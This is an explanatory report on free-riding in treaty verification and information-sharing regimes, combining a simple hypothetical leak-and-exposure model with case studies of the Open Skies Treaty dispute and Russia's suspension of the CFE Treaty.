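# Free-riding in multilateral verification and information-sharing arrangements

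## What free-riding on verification means, with a simple model

In a verification regime, several parties let one another, or a common body, check whether they follow agreed rules. The parties may be states that have promised to limit their weapons, or companies that must keep honest accounts. In a related kind of arrangement, members share reports instead of being inspected, telling one another about attacks or accidents they have suffered so that the others can guard against the same thing. Both kinds of arrangement produce information about their members. If ten states submit to inspection, the inspectors produce ten sets of findings, and each state can read nine sets about other states.

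Free-riding means taking the benefit of what others supply without bearing a share of the burden. In a verification regime, the free-rider is an outsider, meaning a party that has withdrawn from inspection or never accepted it (even if it is still legally a member). It goes on receiving some of what the insiders learn about one another, while they learn little or nothing about it. The outsider usually gains less from saving money than from avoiding exposure, because a party that admits inspectors or reports its own failures gives up secrets, reputation and legal safety. Members of the Open Skies Treaty photograph one another's territory from the air, and a dispute of this kind arose over whether the pictures would still reach a state that had left.

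Free-riding on verification is easy to confuse with the more familiar free-riding on treaties. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) describes the familiar kind, in which a party signs an agreement and then shirks its own duties while benefiting from everyone else's restraint. Verification exists to catch that party. A free-rider on verification avoids the work of checking others, whether or not it follows the rules itself.

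### Findings as public goods and as club goods

Economists classify goods by two properties. In 1954 Paul Samuelson singled out goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, now called non-rival goods. A few years later Richard Musgrave added the second property, excludability, which is whether a supplier can keep people out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the four combinations. Food is a private good, both rival and excludable. Fish in the sea are rival, but nobody can easily keep other boats away. National defence is neither rival nor excludable, so it is a public good in the strict sense. A film in a cinema is a club good, because it is non-rival until the seats run out and the owner can turn people away. James Buchanan developed the theory of clubs in 1965. *Retrospectives*, an article on his work in the Journal of Economic Perspectives,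 says he was responding to Samuelson and wanted a way for each person to pay an individual price for a shared good.

Public goods can go unprovided even when only two people are involved. Suppose that Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100 and that it costs 150 to build. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the station is not built. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that rational members of a large group will not supply a common good, even when they all want it and agree on how to get it, unless someone coerces them or offers a separate benefit to those who contribute. Small groups do better but tend to provide less than would be best for them, and Olson noted a "surprising tendency" for their small members to exploit the large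 ones. Many verification regimes are small groups in this sense, with a handful or a few dozen members of very unequal weight.

Inspection findings are non-rival. A second reader of a report on a missile plant leaves the first reader's copy intact, although the finding may be worth less to the first reader if a competitor has it too, and sharing it may harm the plant's owner. It is much less clear whether findings are excludable, because that depends on technology and law as well as on the good itself. Radio broadcasts, for example, were once open to anyone with a receiver, until digital encryption made it possible to exclude listeners. Inspection reports are a club good if a common body sends them only to members over a secure channel, and a public good if it publishes them. Most real cases lie between the two because findings leak. An insider may pass copies to an ally outside the arrangement.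 An outsider may also observe much the same thing through its national technical means, which are its own satellites and other remote sensors and need no consent from the state observed. The leak rate is the share of the insiders' findings that reaches an outsider by any route.

People can free-ride even on goods from which they could be excluded, as Garrett Cullity points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025). His example is public health care. A hospital could turn away patients who had evaded their taxes, but if it treats them anyway, the incentive to evade remains. Similarly, if a verification regime could withhold its findings from outsiders but chooses not to, they still have an incentive not to contribute.

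### Three problems that need different remedies

People complain of free-riding on verification when any of three things has gone wrong.

The members themselves may contribute too little. A company that reports a break-in bears all the embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to other companies, so it reports late or vaguely, or keeps quiet. This can happen even if there are no outsiders. In the extreme case nobody reports anything, and then, as Cullity observes, there is a free-rider problem without any free-riding, because there are no reports to benefit from. Economists have modelled this kind of shortfall when firms share security information.

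An outsider may receive information about insiders without revealing any about itself. Insiders can then be worse off even when there are plenty of findings, because the information flows only one way. If one of two hostile states knows where the other keeps its tanks, and the other has no such knowledge in return, other states' diligence in filing reports matters little.

The parties with the most to hide are the most likely to stay out of a voluntary regime, because exposure would harm them most. The regime therefore tends to attract the parties whose conduct worries the others least. Inspectors can have full access to its members and find no violations while the parties of most concern go uninspected. However, what a party hides may not break the rules, and this matters a good deal in practice.

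Funding the work of reporting can help with the shortage of contributions, but it does little about a hostile outsider. Withholding findings from outsiders stops them from learning about members while revealing nothing themselves, and it may persuade a hesitant party to remain. However, a party with a dangerous secret will not reveal it in exchange for reports about its neighbours.

### The model

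The illustrative model below was made for this report, and its numbers are hypothetical. It separates two reasons for leaving a regime that look alike from outside.

There are m insiders. Each finding about another party is worth b to the party that reads it, and submitting to inspection costs c. A party that leaves still receives a share L, the leak rate, of the findings about the others. If there is a rival outside the regime, it receives a share M of the findings about a party. The party would suffer harm d if the rival received all of them.

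An insider reads findings about m − 1 others. Staying is therefore worth (m − 1)b − c − M·d, and leaving is worth L(m − 1)b. A party stays if

(1 − L)(m − 1)b ≥ c + M·d

The left side is the information that a party would forfeit by leaving, and the right side is the exposure it would escape. If everything leaks (L = 1), the findings are a pure public good. The left side is then zero, and access to the findings gives no party a reason to accept inspection, however large the regime or valuable its findings. If nothing leaks (L = 0), only members get the findings, which then serve as the separate benefit that Olson thought a group must offer its contributors.

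All the examples use b = 1 and c = 3. In the first, half of the findings leak and there is no rival, so L = 0.5 and M = 0. With ten insiders, each would lose 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 by leaving and escape a cost of 3, so all ten stay. If four then leave for unrelated reasons, such as a change of government, each of the remaining six would lose only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 by leaving. That is less than 3, so each prefers to leave. Every further departure leaves the rest with fewer findings to lose, and the regime unravels even though members value each finding as much as before.

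The six are in Bob and Sally's position. If all of them stayed, each would net 5 − 3 = 2, and if all left, each would get nothing. But a party that leaves alone while the other five stay gets 2.5. With ten insiders, a party that expects the other nine to stay does best by staying too, but a shock could take the regime below its critical size. That size is seven at this leak rate. It would be four if nothing leaked, thirteen at L = 0.75 and thirty-one at L = 0.9, so a large regime can survive leaks that would break up a small one.

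In the second example, the same six insiders stop the leak completely. An insider who left would now lose all five findings about the others, worth 5, and gain only 3, so all six stay. This is the case for a contributors-only rule, which gives access to pooled information only to those who supply their own.

### What exclusion costs

The case against such a rule comes from the same property of information that makes free-riding possible. Another reader doesn't use up the information, so turning one away destroys value without saving anything. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter of Buchanan's 1968 book on the subject, states the orthodox position that excluding anyone from a pure public good is inefficient once the good exists.

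The model gives some idea of when this objection should win. If we add two parties that will never accept inspection to the earlier case of ten insiders and a leak rate of one half, each of the two receives 0.5 × 10 = 5 worth of findings. Plugging the leak would destroy 10 units of value without changing the membership, because all ten insiders were staying anyway. With six insiders and four outsiders, the leak gives the outsiders 3 each, or 12 in all, but that value would not have lasted, because the six insiders were about to leave and the findings would have ended with their departure. Exclusion is easy to defend when it changes somebody's decision about whether to submit to inspection. Otherwise it mostly deprives outsiders without benefiting insiders, unless the outsider is a rival that would use the findings to do harm.

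The sums above omit the harm that withholding safety information can do to bystanders. Suppose the members of a pool discover that a common type of valve sticks under pressure, and don't tell a plant whose owner has refused to join. The owner may deserve to be excluded, but the decision also endangers the people who live next to the plant, who had no say in whether it joined. A contributors-only rule is therefore harder to justify for safety information than for photographs of airfields. It may also hurt the members themselves, if an accident at one plant damages the reputation of all.

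### Leaving in order not to be seen

In the third example there are again ten insiders, and nothing leaks to a party that leaves (L = 0). But the rival now obtains every finding about the party deciding whether to leave (M = 1), with a harm of d = 8. By leaving, that party would forfeit 9 and escape 3 + 8 = 11, so it leaves even though it will receive nothing outside.

Such a party looks like a free-rider but isn't one. A stricter contributors-only rule would not make it stay, because L is already zero. The insiders would have to reduce what reaches the rival (the party stays once M falls to 0.75) or make the findings less harmful. If the rival is a former member that relies on leaked findings, L and M describe the same channel, so a leak makes leaving more attractive and staying more dangerous.

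The literature on this second motive is better developed. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when an agreement to stop would save both sides the expense. They argue that states avoid such agreements because inspectors who can confirm compliance will also learn things that help an enemy. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain the arming, they argue, because a state could always dispel that fear by admitting enough inspectors.

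Their formal model has two states. One may secretly invest in arms at a cost k, and the investment succeeds in any given period with probability λ. The other state watches, and detects an investment with probability τ. A deal creates a surplus S, which is the value that both sides save by avoiding arming and conflict. When the watching state relies on its own intelligence alone, a deal is possible only if

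δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where δ discounts the future, W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had its new weapons, and V is what it would get if the other side caught and punished it. The left side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the weapons appear or because the watcher notices the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Better monitoring raises τ, and for any given temptation there is a minimum level that will do. Inspections can always reach that minimum. But they also show the watching state where the other is weak, and beyond some level of openness it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the bargain. So there is a floor under the necessary openness and a ceiling above the safe amount, and a deal with inspections exists only where the floor is no higher than the ceiling.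 If openness carried no military risk, a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The historical cases give the idea some support. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". But large warships took years to build in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work, and the naval powers limited them by treaty without any inspections. When every party can see enough from outside, none has to agree to expose itself, so none can free-ride by avoiding exposure while others accept it.

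Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War best shows why refusing verification is not an admission of cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the threat to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong, because Iraq also planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspectors would have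 been in the way. But they are right that refusal shows only that a party has something to hide, not what it is hiding.

Changing the method of inspection can sometimes remove the obstacle. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty that followed relied on much narrower access, including a sensor at a production plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In the simple model, the negotiators cut d and kept most of b. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a party has complied can also work, if all sides trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep other states' spies off the team. The second condition was not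 met in Iraq.

Coe and Vaynman's analysis has only two parties, so it has no third party to pick up what leaks and no counterpart to L. The danger comes from the inspecting state itself rather than from an outside rival. In the simple model, the harm d can also come from a fellow insider, and rules about outsiders will not reduce that harm.

### Who gathers the findings

Who holds the findings, and so who could withhold them, depends on how a regime gathers them. Dai explains the differences between treaties by whether governments want to protect the victims of a violation and whether those victims can easily detect it themselves. Nobody feels the effect of a secret weapons programme until very late, and governments are themselves the potential victims, so they pay for a central inspectorate, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In trade,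 an exporter notices at once when a foreign government blocks its goods and complains to its own government, which takes the case to the World Trade Organization. Victims of human rights abuses know what has happened to them, but the culprit is their own state, so private organisations have to report the abuse. Under many environmental treaties, victims cannot trace the damage to its source, so private organisations do most of the detection there too.

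Dai discusses who does the monitoring but not who may read the results. Her scheme still suggests where a contributors-only rule could work. A central inspectorate can restrict its reports to members, while an organisation that relies on publicity cannot, and would not want to. She also warns against copying one treaty's strong inspection procedures into another where governments have no comparable interest in the results.

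Monitors also face free-rider problems. A firm that pays to document a foreign trade barrier may help its whole industry, including its competitors. Dai finds that monitoring often happens anyway, sometimes because whoever raises the alarm can shape the settlement to its own advantage, and sometimes because a few states want the information enough to pay for the entire system. But those states cannot undergo monitoring on another state's behalf. Dai notes that with human rights treaties, a state that votes for an international body to monitor others is also voting to be monitored itself. States have therefore given these bodies little authority and preferred to report on themselves, which has worked poorly. A 1992 United Nations survey covered 164 parties to the main human rights conventions, and nearly all of them were behind on at least one report.

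### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all parties are identical, but real parties differ. A state with good satellites learns less from inspections than a state without any, so its b is lower and it loses less by leaving. Findings about a feared neighbour are worth more than findings about a distant friend, and losing one important member can do more harm than losing several minor ones.

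Unequal values can also help sustain a regime if side payments are possible. In the first example, the regime of six insiders was about to collapse. Suppose that one of them values each finding at 2 while the others value it at 1. That party could pay each of the other five 0.5 to stay, or 2.5 in all. It would still gain 10 − 3 − 2.5 = 4.5, compared with nothing if the regime collapsed. The regime survives, and the member that values it most bears more than its share of the cost, much as Olson described.

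Repeated play matters at least as much. The six who preferred to leave were comparing 2 inside with 2.5 outside, as if the other five would stay. A party that expects its exit to bring the regime down next year should compare 2 every year with 2.5 once and nothing afterwards, and it will stay unless it values next year's payoff at less than a fifth of this year's. On this reasoning, small regimes should be sturdier than the first example suggests if each member believes its departure would be fatal, which hardly any member of a large regime can believe.

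The value of a finding is not really constant either. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) derives the paradoxical result that states will use verification technology less often as it improves. An inspectorate that deters cheating may produce few findings of interest, so counting findings could undervalue it.

Finally, people resent being taken advantage of. Cullity describes experiments and theory on the "sucker effect", a reluctance to contribute while others free-ride, even when contributing would leave them better off. If governments and companies share this reluctance, some insiders will leave a regime even when, by the inequality, they would do better to stay, and a visible free-rider will do more damage than its share of the findings would suggest.

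## Open Skies: the dispute over sharing flight images with a state that had left

The Treaty on Open Skies allows its members to photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, before there were satellites, and the Soviet Union rejected it as espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. Governments signed the treaty in 1992, and it came into force on 1 January 2002. At its height it had 34 members, including the United States, Russia and most of NATO, according to *The Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf 2021), a briefing for the US Congress. The United States left on 22 November 2020, and Russia followed about thirteen months later. Before leaving, Russia accused the remaining members of planning to pass pictures of its territory to the Americans, even though Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States.

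### How the flights worked

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may carry out. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one, so a state must accept flights to gain the right to make them. Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel at the German research institute SWP, listed the quotas in 2020. The United States had a quota of 42 flights, as did Russia and Belarus as a single group. Germany, France, Britain and several others had 12 each, and small states such as Portugal had two. No member could use more than half of its active quota on any one other member, so the United States and Russia could each fly over the other at most 21 times a year.

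The observing state gives 72 hours' notice of its arrival but reveals its route only after its team has landed. The flight can begin 24 hours after the team submits its plan and must end within 96 hours of the team's arrival. The host may ask for changes because of weather or flight safety, but it cannot close any site to the cameras, including military bases. Officers from the host country fly with the visitors and watch the sensors, which experts from the member states have already certified. The cameras may resolve objects down to 30 centimetres. According to Richter, that is enough to tell a battle tank from an infantry fighting vehicle, though the flights cannot pick up radio and radar emissions or the software in a guidance system.

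After the flight, representatives of both states seal the film or tape together. The observing state normally keeps an original and the host gets a duplicate or a second original. Every other member receives a report of the mission within a week and can then buy copies of the images. One flight can therefore serve 34 governments, including those with no aircraft or satellites of their own. They pay for the copies, but their larger obligation is to accept flights over their own territory.

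### Who may have the pictures

Article IX of the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) gives every member "the right to request and receive from the observing Party copies of data" from any flight, including flights in which it took no part. A member that requests copies must also notify the state that was photographed. Under another clause of the article, the data are available to members and "shall be used exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". Richter interprets the treaty as prohibiting members from passing findings to a state outside it.

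Article IX thus limits the images to contributing states, but the rule has gaps. It does not expressly forbid members to pass images on. That prohibition has to be inferred from the named recipients and the limit on use, and an ally of the United States could argue that showing Washington a picture of Russian armour serves the treaty's purpose of greater military openness. The duty to notify the photographed state also helps only a little. If Denmark ordered copies of images from a British flight over Russia, Russia would be told about the order but not about any further copies Denmark made.

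Another gap is that any legal member has a right to copies, even one that refuses inspection flights. From 2012 Georgia refused all Russian flights because Russia had recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as independent states. Georgia also stopped flying over Russia, but it remained a member, and Article IX did not take away its right to order copies of other members' pictures of Russia. Russia responded in autumn 2017 by refusing to agree to the next year's quotas while Georgia remained closed to its flights, and there were no regular flights anywhere in 2018.

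The members could have tightened the data rules fairly easily, without amending the treaty. An amendment needs every member's approval and then ratification, which took almost ten years for the original treaty. But Article X(5) allows the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the members' standing body in Vienna, to settle "arrangements for the sharing and availability of data" itself, and its decision does not count as an amendment. This power covers only two sections of Article IX, one on recordings made on media other than photographic film and the other on the right to copies. The commission could probably have attached conditions to the supply of copies, but a government might have objected if the decision also rewrote the permitted uses, which are limited in a different section. The commission decides by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection from a member,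 so each US ally in the treaty could still veto a decision after the United States had left and lost its own veto.

### From the American exit to the Russian one

The Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, complaining that Russia had limited flights over its Baltic exclave of Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres and kept aircraft 10 kilometres away from the breakaway Georgian regions. Davis found in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that no other member thought these restrictions serious enough to endanger the treaty. Within days the Russian Foreign Ministry warned Washington not to count on keeping access to the data. In October Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov predicted that America's allies would face "a conflict of obligations", as Reif and Bugos reported in *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues* (2020).

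On 12 November, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, made two demands of the remaining members. The Russian state news agency, TASS, reported them in *Russia to seek guarantees of flights over US facilities*. He wanted the members to confirm in a legally binding document that they would not close any part of their territory to Russian flights, even where there were American bases. He also wanted them to promise not to give the United States any data from flights over Russia.

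On 11 December Russia submitted a draft decision to the commission that would have tightened the rules on data security and restated the right to fly over all of a member's territory. (An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, discussed below, dates the draft to November.) The members agreed to discuss it on 25 January 2021. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that President Putin remarked on 17 December that flights by NATO members would "make everything available to our US partners". On 22 December, however, the Foreign Ministry sent the other members a diplomatic note asking them to accept the draft in advance, in legally binding form, before 1 January, or Russia would begin to withdraw.

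Sixteen European members, including France and Germany, refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the commission. Others sent similar replies, and some did not answer. On 15 January 2021, ten days before the planned discussion, Russia announced that it was starting domestic procedures to withdraw.

Russian officials set a new condition in February, saying they might reconsider if the United States returned to the treaty. President Biden had criticised the American withdrawal as a candidate, but rejoining would normally have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. On 27 May his administration told Russia that it would not rejoin, and Russia gave formal notice on 18 June. Reif and Bugos reported in *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* (2021) that Ryabkov again cited the refused guarantees at a conference of the members in July and told them that "the train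 has left". The Russian exit took effect on 18 December 2021.

### Whether the complaint was justified

Russia based its argument on reciprocity. Until the United States left the treaty in November 2020, each country could photograph the other from the air. Afterwards Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia, and if they passed their images to Washington, the United States would lose little by leaving. If the allies also kept Russian aircraft away from American bases in Europe, Russia would lose sight of American forces there as well.

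The flights were already lopsided. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) reports that almost one-third of the more than 1,500 flights since 2002 were over Russia and Belarus. NATO members had agreed not to inspect one another, so they spent much of their quotas on Russia. The United States flew almost exclusively there, while only 12% of Russia's flights went over the United States. In 2019 the United States made 18 flights over Russia, and Russia made seven over the United States. Andrei Kelin, the Russian ambassador in London, argued in RUSI's *Open Skies Clouded by Sham and Ambiguity* that the right to buy copies made the imbalance worse. He has a point, because a NATO member could buy its allies' pictures of Russia, whereas many of the pictures Russia could buy from NATO members were of Russia itself. But these imbalances had existed for years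 without driving Russia out, so they cannot by themselves explain the ultimatum.

European governments and outside analysts mainly replied to Russia that the treaty already restricted the data, that it already gave every member the right to photograph any point on another's territory, and that a further pledge would only have repeated what the members had promised in 1992. This is persuasive about the bases, because the treaty explicitly grants the right to overfly them. It is less persuasive about the images, because the treaty only implies the prohibition, and Russia's draft decision would at least have stated it plainly.

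Critics also doubted that a written guarantee could prevent a secret transfer, since a government willing to break the treaty would break the guarantee too. The demand concerning flights over American bases was easier to check, because Russia would know at once if Germany refused one and could complain publicly. Reif and Bugos reported in *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* (2020) that Russia had flown over Germany in August 2020, three months after the American announcement, on a route that included the air bases at Ramstein and Spangdahlem. But if a German officer gave an American colleague a copy of an image, Russia would probably never find out. A guarantee was therefore least useful against the breach that would have been hardest to detect. It might have discouraged some governments by making it more embarrassing to get caught, but this is a modest benefit.

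The last answer was that the images would have added little to what the Americans already had from their satellites. This argument concerns how much harm a transfer could do, whether or not one took place.

Nobody has publicly shown that a transfer took place. At the commission's meeting on 25 January 2021, the Russian delegate, Konstantin Gavrilov, claimed to have "clear evidence" that Washington had asked its allies to sign documents promising to keep supplying the data and to refuse Russian flights over American bases. *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports the claim but no document supporting it, and neither Graef nor Davis records any images reaching the United States after its exit. There may also have been few new images to share. According to Graef, Russia stopped its own flights in late 2020 and imposed quarantine rules on visiting teams that "essentially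 ruled out" carrying out the treaty on time.

The suspicion that allies would share flight images was nevertheless reasonable. Richter, who wanted Russia to stay in the treaty, acknowledged in June 2020 that Moscow would probably "rightly suspect" such transfers, because allies exchange intelligence all the time. He thought Russia's own allies had probably kept it informed about the treaty on conventional forces in Europe after it suspended its participation in 2007.

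Several observers thought the demand had more to do with status than with security. According to the Carnegie Endowment analysis, Russia chiefly wanted political equality with the United States and welcomed the chance to play up differences within NATO. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary-general of NATO, told The Economist that the Russians wanted to show they would not be "pushed around". The ultimatum fits this reading. Russia already had a draft before the commission and a date for discussing it, so demanding acceptance over the new year holiday had no obvious benefit if it was mainly worried about its data.

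The Carnegie analysis also blames the European members and Canada for not taking Russia's concerns seriously. They waited, perhaps hoping that Biden would rejoin or that Russia would back down, and never worked out a common proposal. If they had no intention of passing images on, they would have given up little by agreeing to a commission decision on how copies were handled. Such a decision might at least have shown whether Russia could be satisfied, though it is doubtful that it could.

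### The dispute in the model

By its own account, Russia was in the position of the party in the earlier model's third example. That party loses 9 by leaving but escapes 11, because an outside rival sees every finding about it. Lavrov's second demand sought to reduce M, the share of those findings that reaches the rival. The satellite argument is about d, the harm done if the rival sees everything. In the example d is 8, but if it were 6 or less, the party would stay even if every picture leaked, because leaving would let it escape no more than 3 + 6 = 9, the same amount it would lose.

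This account has a difficulty, because the Americans, as members, had been able to see all the pictures of Russia since 2002, and Russia had put up with it. In 2020 the United States left, and Russia received less in return. Suppose that findings about the United States were worth 4 to Russia, findings about each of the other eight members were worth 1, and the burden of membership was 11. While the United States was a member, Russia received 12, so it stayed. Once the Americans had left, it received only 8. If its pictures still reached them, the burden was still 11, and Russia did better to leave.

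On these invented numbers, either of Russia's successive conditions would have kept it in the treaty. A watertight guarantee would have reduced its costs to 3, and an American return would have restored the 12. The change of terms in early 2021 therefore does not prove bad faith. The value of 4 for images of the United States seems too high, however, since Russia made only seven flights there in 2019, against a ceiling of 21. It may have valued the right to fly over America on equal terms more than the images themselves. If so, the status explanation and the reciprocity argument are more alike than they look, but a promise about data would have addressed only part of Russia's loss.

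### Why satellites made leaving cheap for the United States

American officials said in May 2020 that US and commercial satellites could supply the same pictures faster and at less cost, as TRT World reported in *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*. Russia wanted the Americans to lose the images if they left, but if the officials were right, that loss was small and the contributors-only rule gave the United States little reason to stay. In the model with ten insiders, a party that leaves forfeits nine findings and escapes a cost of 3. If its satellites already show it enough that each finding is worth less than a third of a unit, it will leave even when no findings leak and no rival is watching.

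Other members valued the flights more than the United States did. Russia relied more on the treaty for information because its satellites are inferior to America's. Most members had little or no satellite coverage of their own, and Davis notes that the flights gave them an independent source of intelligence. So the United States, whose departure started the dispute, had the least to lose from exclusion, while the small and medium-sized states that had the most to lose had no wish to leave.

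Satellites only partly replace the flights, however. They follow fixed orbits, and clouds block their cameras, while an aircraft can fly beneath the clouds on a route the observing state picks at short notice. Richter puts more weight on the joint crews. Because both sides take the pictures together, neither can later claim they are fake, and a government can use them in a diplomatic argument without first deciding which secrets to reveal. Some in Congress seem to have taken the loss seriously. A law passed in January 2021 required the new administration to report on how it would replace the intelligence and military contacts that came with membership.

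The United States had also planned to share its own imagery with allies in place of Open Skies pictures. That might have made up for the loss, but the allies would have depended on whatever Washington chose to release, whereas the treaty had given them a source of images that no other government selected for them.

Leaving had another disadvantage for the United States while Russia remained a member. Members of Congress pointed out that more than 35,000 American troops were deployed in countries that Russian aircraft could still photograph, and Defense Department officials had said that no agreements required those countries to warn American forces of a flight. Sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers argued in May 2020 that an American exit would favour Russia, because Russia could still observe American forces in Europe while American aircraft could no longer fly over Russia.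 Russia made the opposite complaint. Which side was right depended on whether the allies shared their images with the United States and kept the bases on their territory open to Russian flights, the two points covered by Lavrov's demands. Russia responded to the American departure by leaving too, which ended its flights over the American bases and so removed the main exposure that the United States still had.

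### What remained

The members that had refused Russia's demands lost more. Flights over Russia and Belarus had made up almost a third of the total, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. NATO members still had no reason to inspect one another, so only a few countries were worth visiting, such as Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. The members also lost regular contact with Russian officers. In October 2021 some members still applied to fly over Russia in 2022, but Russia declined. By the end of 2021 the members had not agreed on the next year's quotas, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to members without their own.

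Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft and equipment, and the Russian Foreign Ministry said in June 2021 that Belarus would withdraw too. It stayed in the treaty but neither made nor accepted flights in 2022. Vasily Pavlov, a Belarusian diplomat, told the review conference in October 2025 that the two withdrawals had cut the treaty's area by 80% (BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, *MFA: Belarus stays within Open Skies Treaty despite challenges*, 2025). He complained that Germany and Romania had refused even to discuss leasing an aircraft to Belarus.

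Belarus still has the same right to copies as any other member, and Russia is its closest ally. Belarus could therefore pass images to Moscow, just as Russia feared other members would pass them to Washington. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and with so few flights, Belarus may have little worth passing on.

The 2025 conference ended without an agreed final document. The eight Nordic and Baltic members blamed Belarus alone in their closing statement, *OSCC Review Conference* (2025), published by Iceland's mission in Vienna. They look forward to full implementation of the treaty only once Russia's aggression against Ukraine has ended. Observation flights continue on a small scale. RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* reported that Bosnia and Herzegovina had announced one for September 2026, with a Romanian aircraft and partners from the Benelux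 countries, Spain and Portugal.

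## Conventional forces in Europe: four years of data for a state that refused inspection

From December 2007, Russia refused every inspection under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and supplied none of the data the treaty required. For almost four years, the NATO members still sent it detailed accounts of their own forces, so Russia didn't need a friendly state to pass the information on. A decade later, in the Open Skies dispute, Russia itself complained that a state outside the treaty would go on receiving pictures of the states inside it.

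### The yearly count and the inspections

Sixteen NATO countries and six members of the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. It limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each side could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. By 2007 it had 30 parties, 22 of them in NATO. In *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty*, Rosa Hernández (2023) credits the treaty's inspections and other openness measures with helping to destroy more than 72,000 pieces of equipment.

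Every December each party told the others what weapons it would hold on 1 January and where it kept them. It also had to report changes during the year, such as a rise or fall of 10% or more in a unit's holdings. Inspectors could then visit a declared site and compare what they found with the declaration. The host could refuse a visit only if too many inspections were already under way on its territory, and could delay one only for reasons beyond its control. The December figures also helped to determine how many inspections each state had to accept the following year. Russia had been hosting about 50 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*.

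### A suspension the treaty did not provide for

The parties agreed on a revised treaty in 1999 to account for NATO's new members, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia objected to the delay, to the Baltic states' absence from the treaty, and to limits on the forces it could station on its own northern and southern flanks. In July 2007 President Putin gave 150 days' notice, and on 12 December Russia suspended the treaty.

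A party could withdraw from the treaty on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but no clause allowed it to suspend the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists objections or reservations from Britain, Romania, the United States, Turkey, Canada and the Czech Republic (the Netherlands keeps the treaty's official records). Russia replied in July 2008 that a state with the right to leave the treaty permanently could also suspend it temporarily, citing the legal maxim that the greater includes the lesser.

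A state that withdraws from the treaty no longer has to supply its own data, but it also loses its right to other parties' data. Russia stopped supplying data without withdrawing. It kept its seat in the treaty's consultative group in Vienna and went on receiving the other parties' data, which left it better off than withdrawal would have.

Russia had not claimed a right to the data, however. Its notice described the treaty as suspended "in relations between" Russia and the other parties. Under the general law of treaties, a valid suspension releases both sides from their duties to each other, so the allies could have stopped sending data immediately if they had accepted Russia's argument. But they insisted that the suspension was invalid, so they had to treat the treaty as still in force and needed another legal ground for withholding data.

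### Why the allies kept sending data

On the day of the suspension, NATO announced that its members would not "respond in kind at this stage", and they took part in the data exchange that week. They did the same in each of the next three years, so Russia received four annual sets of figures from them and gave none in return. The allies also kept asking to inspect Russian forces. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (5) (C) Report* (2011) records that Russia had turned down 90 requests by the end of November 2010, 31 of them that year. After the first few, the requests had little chance of success, but they made it harder for Russia to argue that everyone had let the obligation lapse.

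The allies wanted to preserve the treaty and make it possible for Russia to return to it. They offered to move towards ratifying the revised treaty while Russia carried out its promises on Georgia and Moldova. When that failed, in June 2010 they proposed talks on a new framework. American and Russian negotiators met seven times in the following six months, and all 30 parties met six times with the six NATO members that had never joined. Cutting off Russia's data while asking it to return would have been awkward.

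The allies' position suggests that they also wanted to avoid blame, though they did not announce this as a reason. They had refused to ratify the revised treaty, which gave Russia a grievance. If they had stopped sending data in 2007, Russia could have said that both sides had abandoned the old treaty and that NATO had blocked the new one.

The allies also risked little by waiting. The State Department judged that none of the compliance problems it described, including Russia's, was militarily significant to the United States or to NATO as a whole. Russia also still supplied less precise figures under separate arrangements. American officials inferred from one set of these figures that most of the equipment of two Russian units had moved to the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

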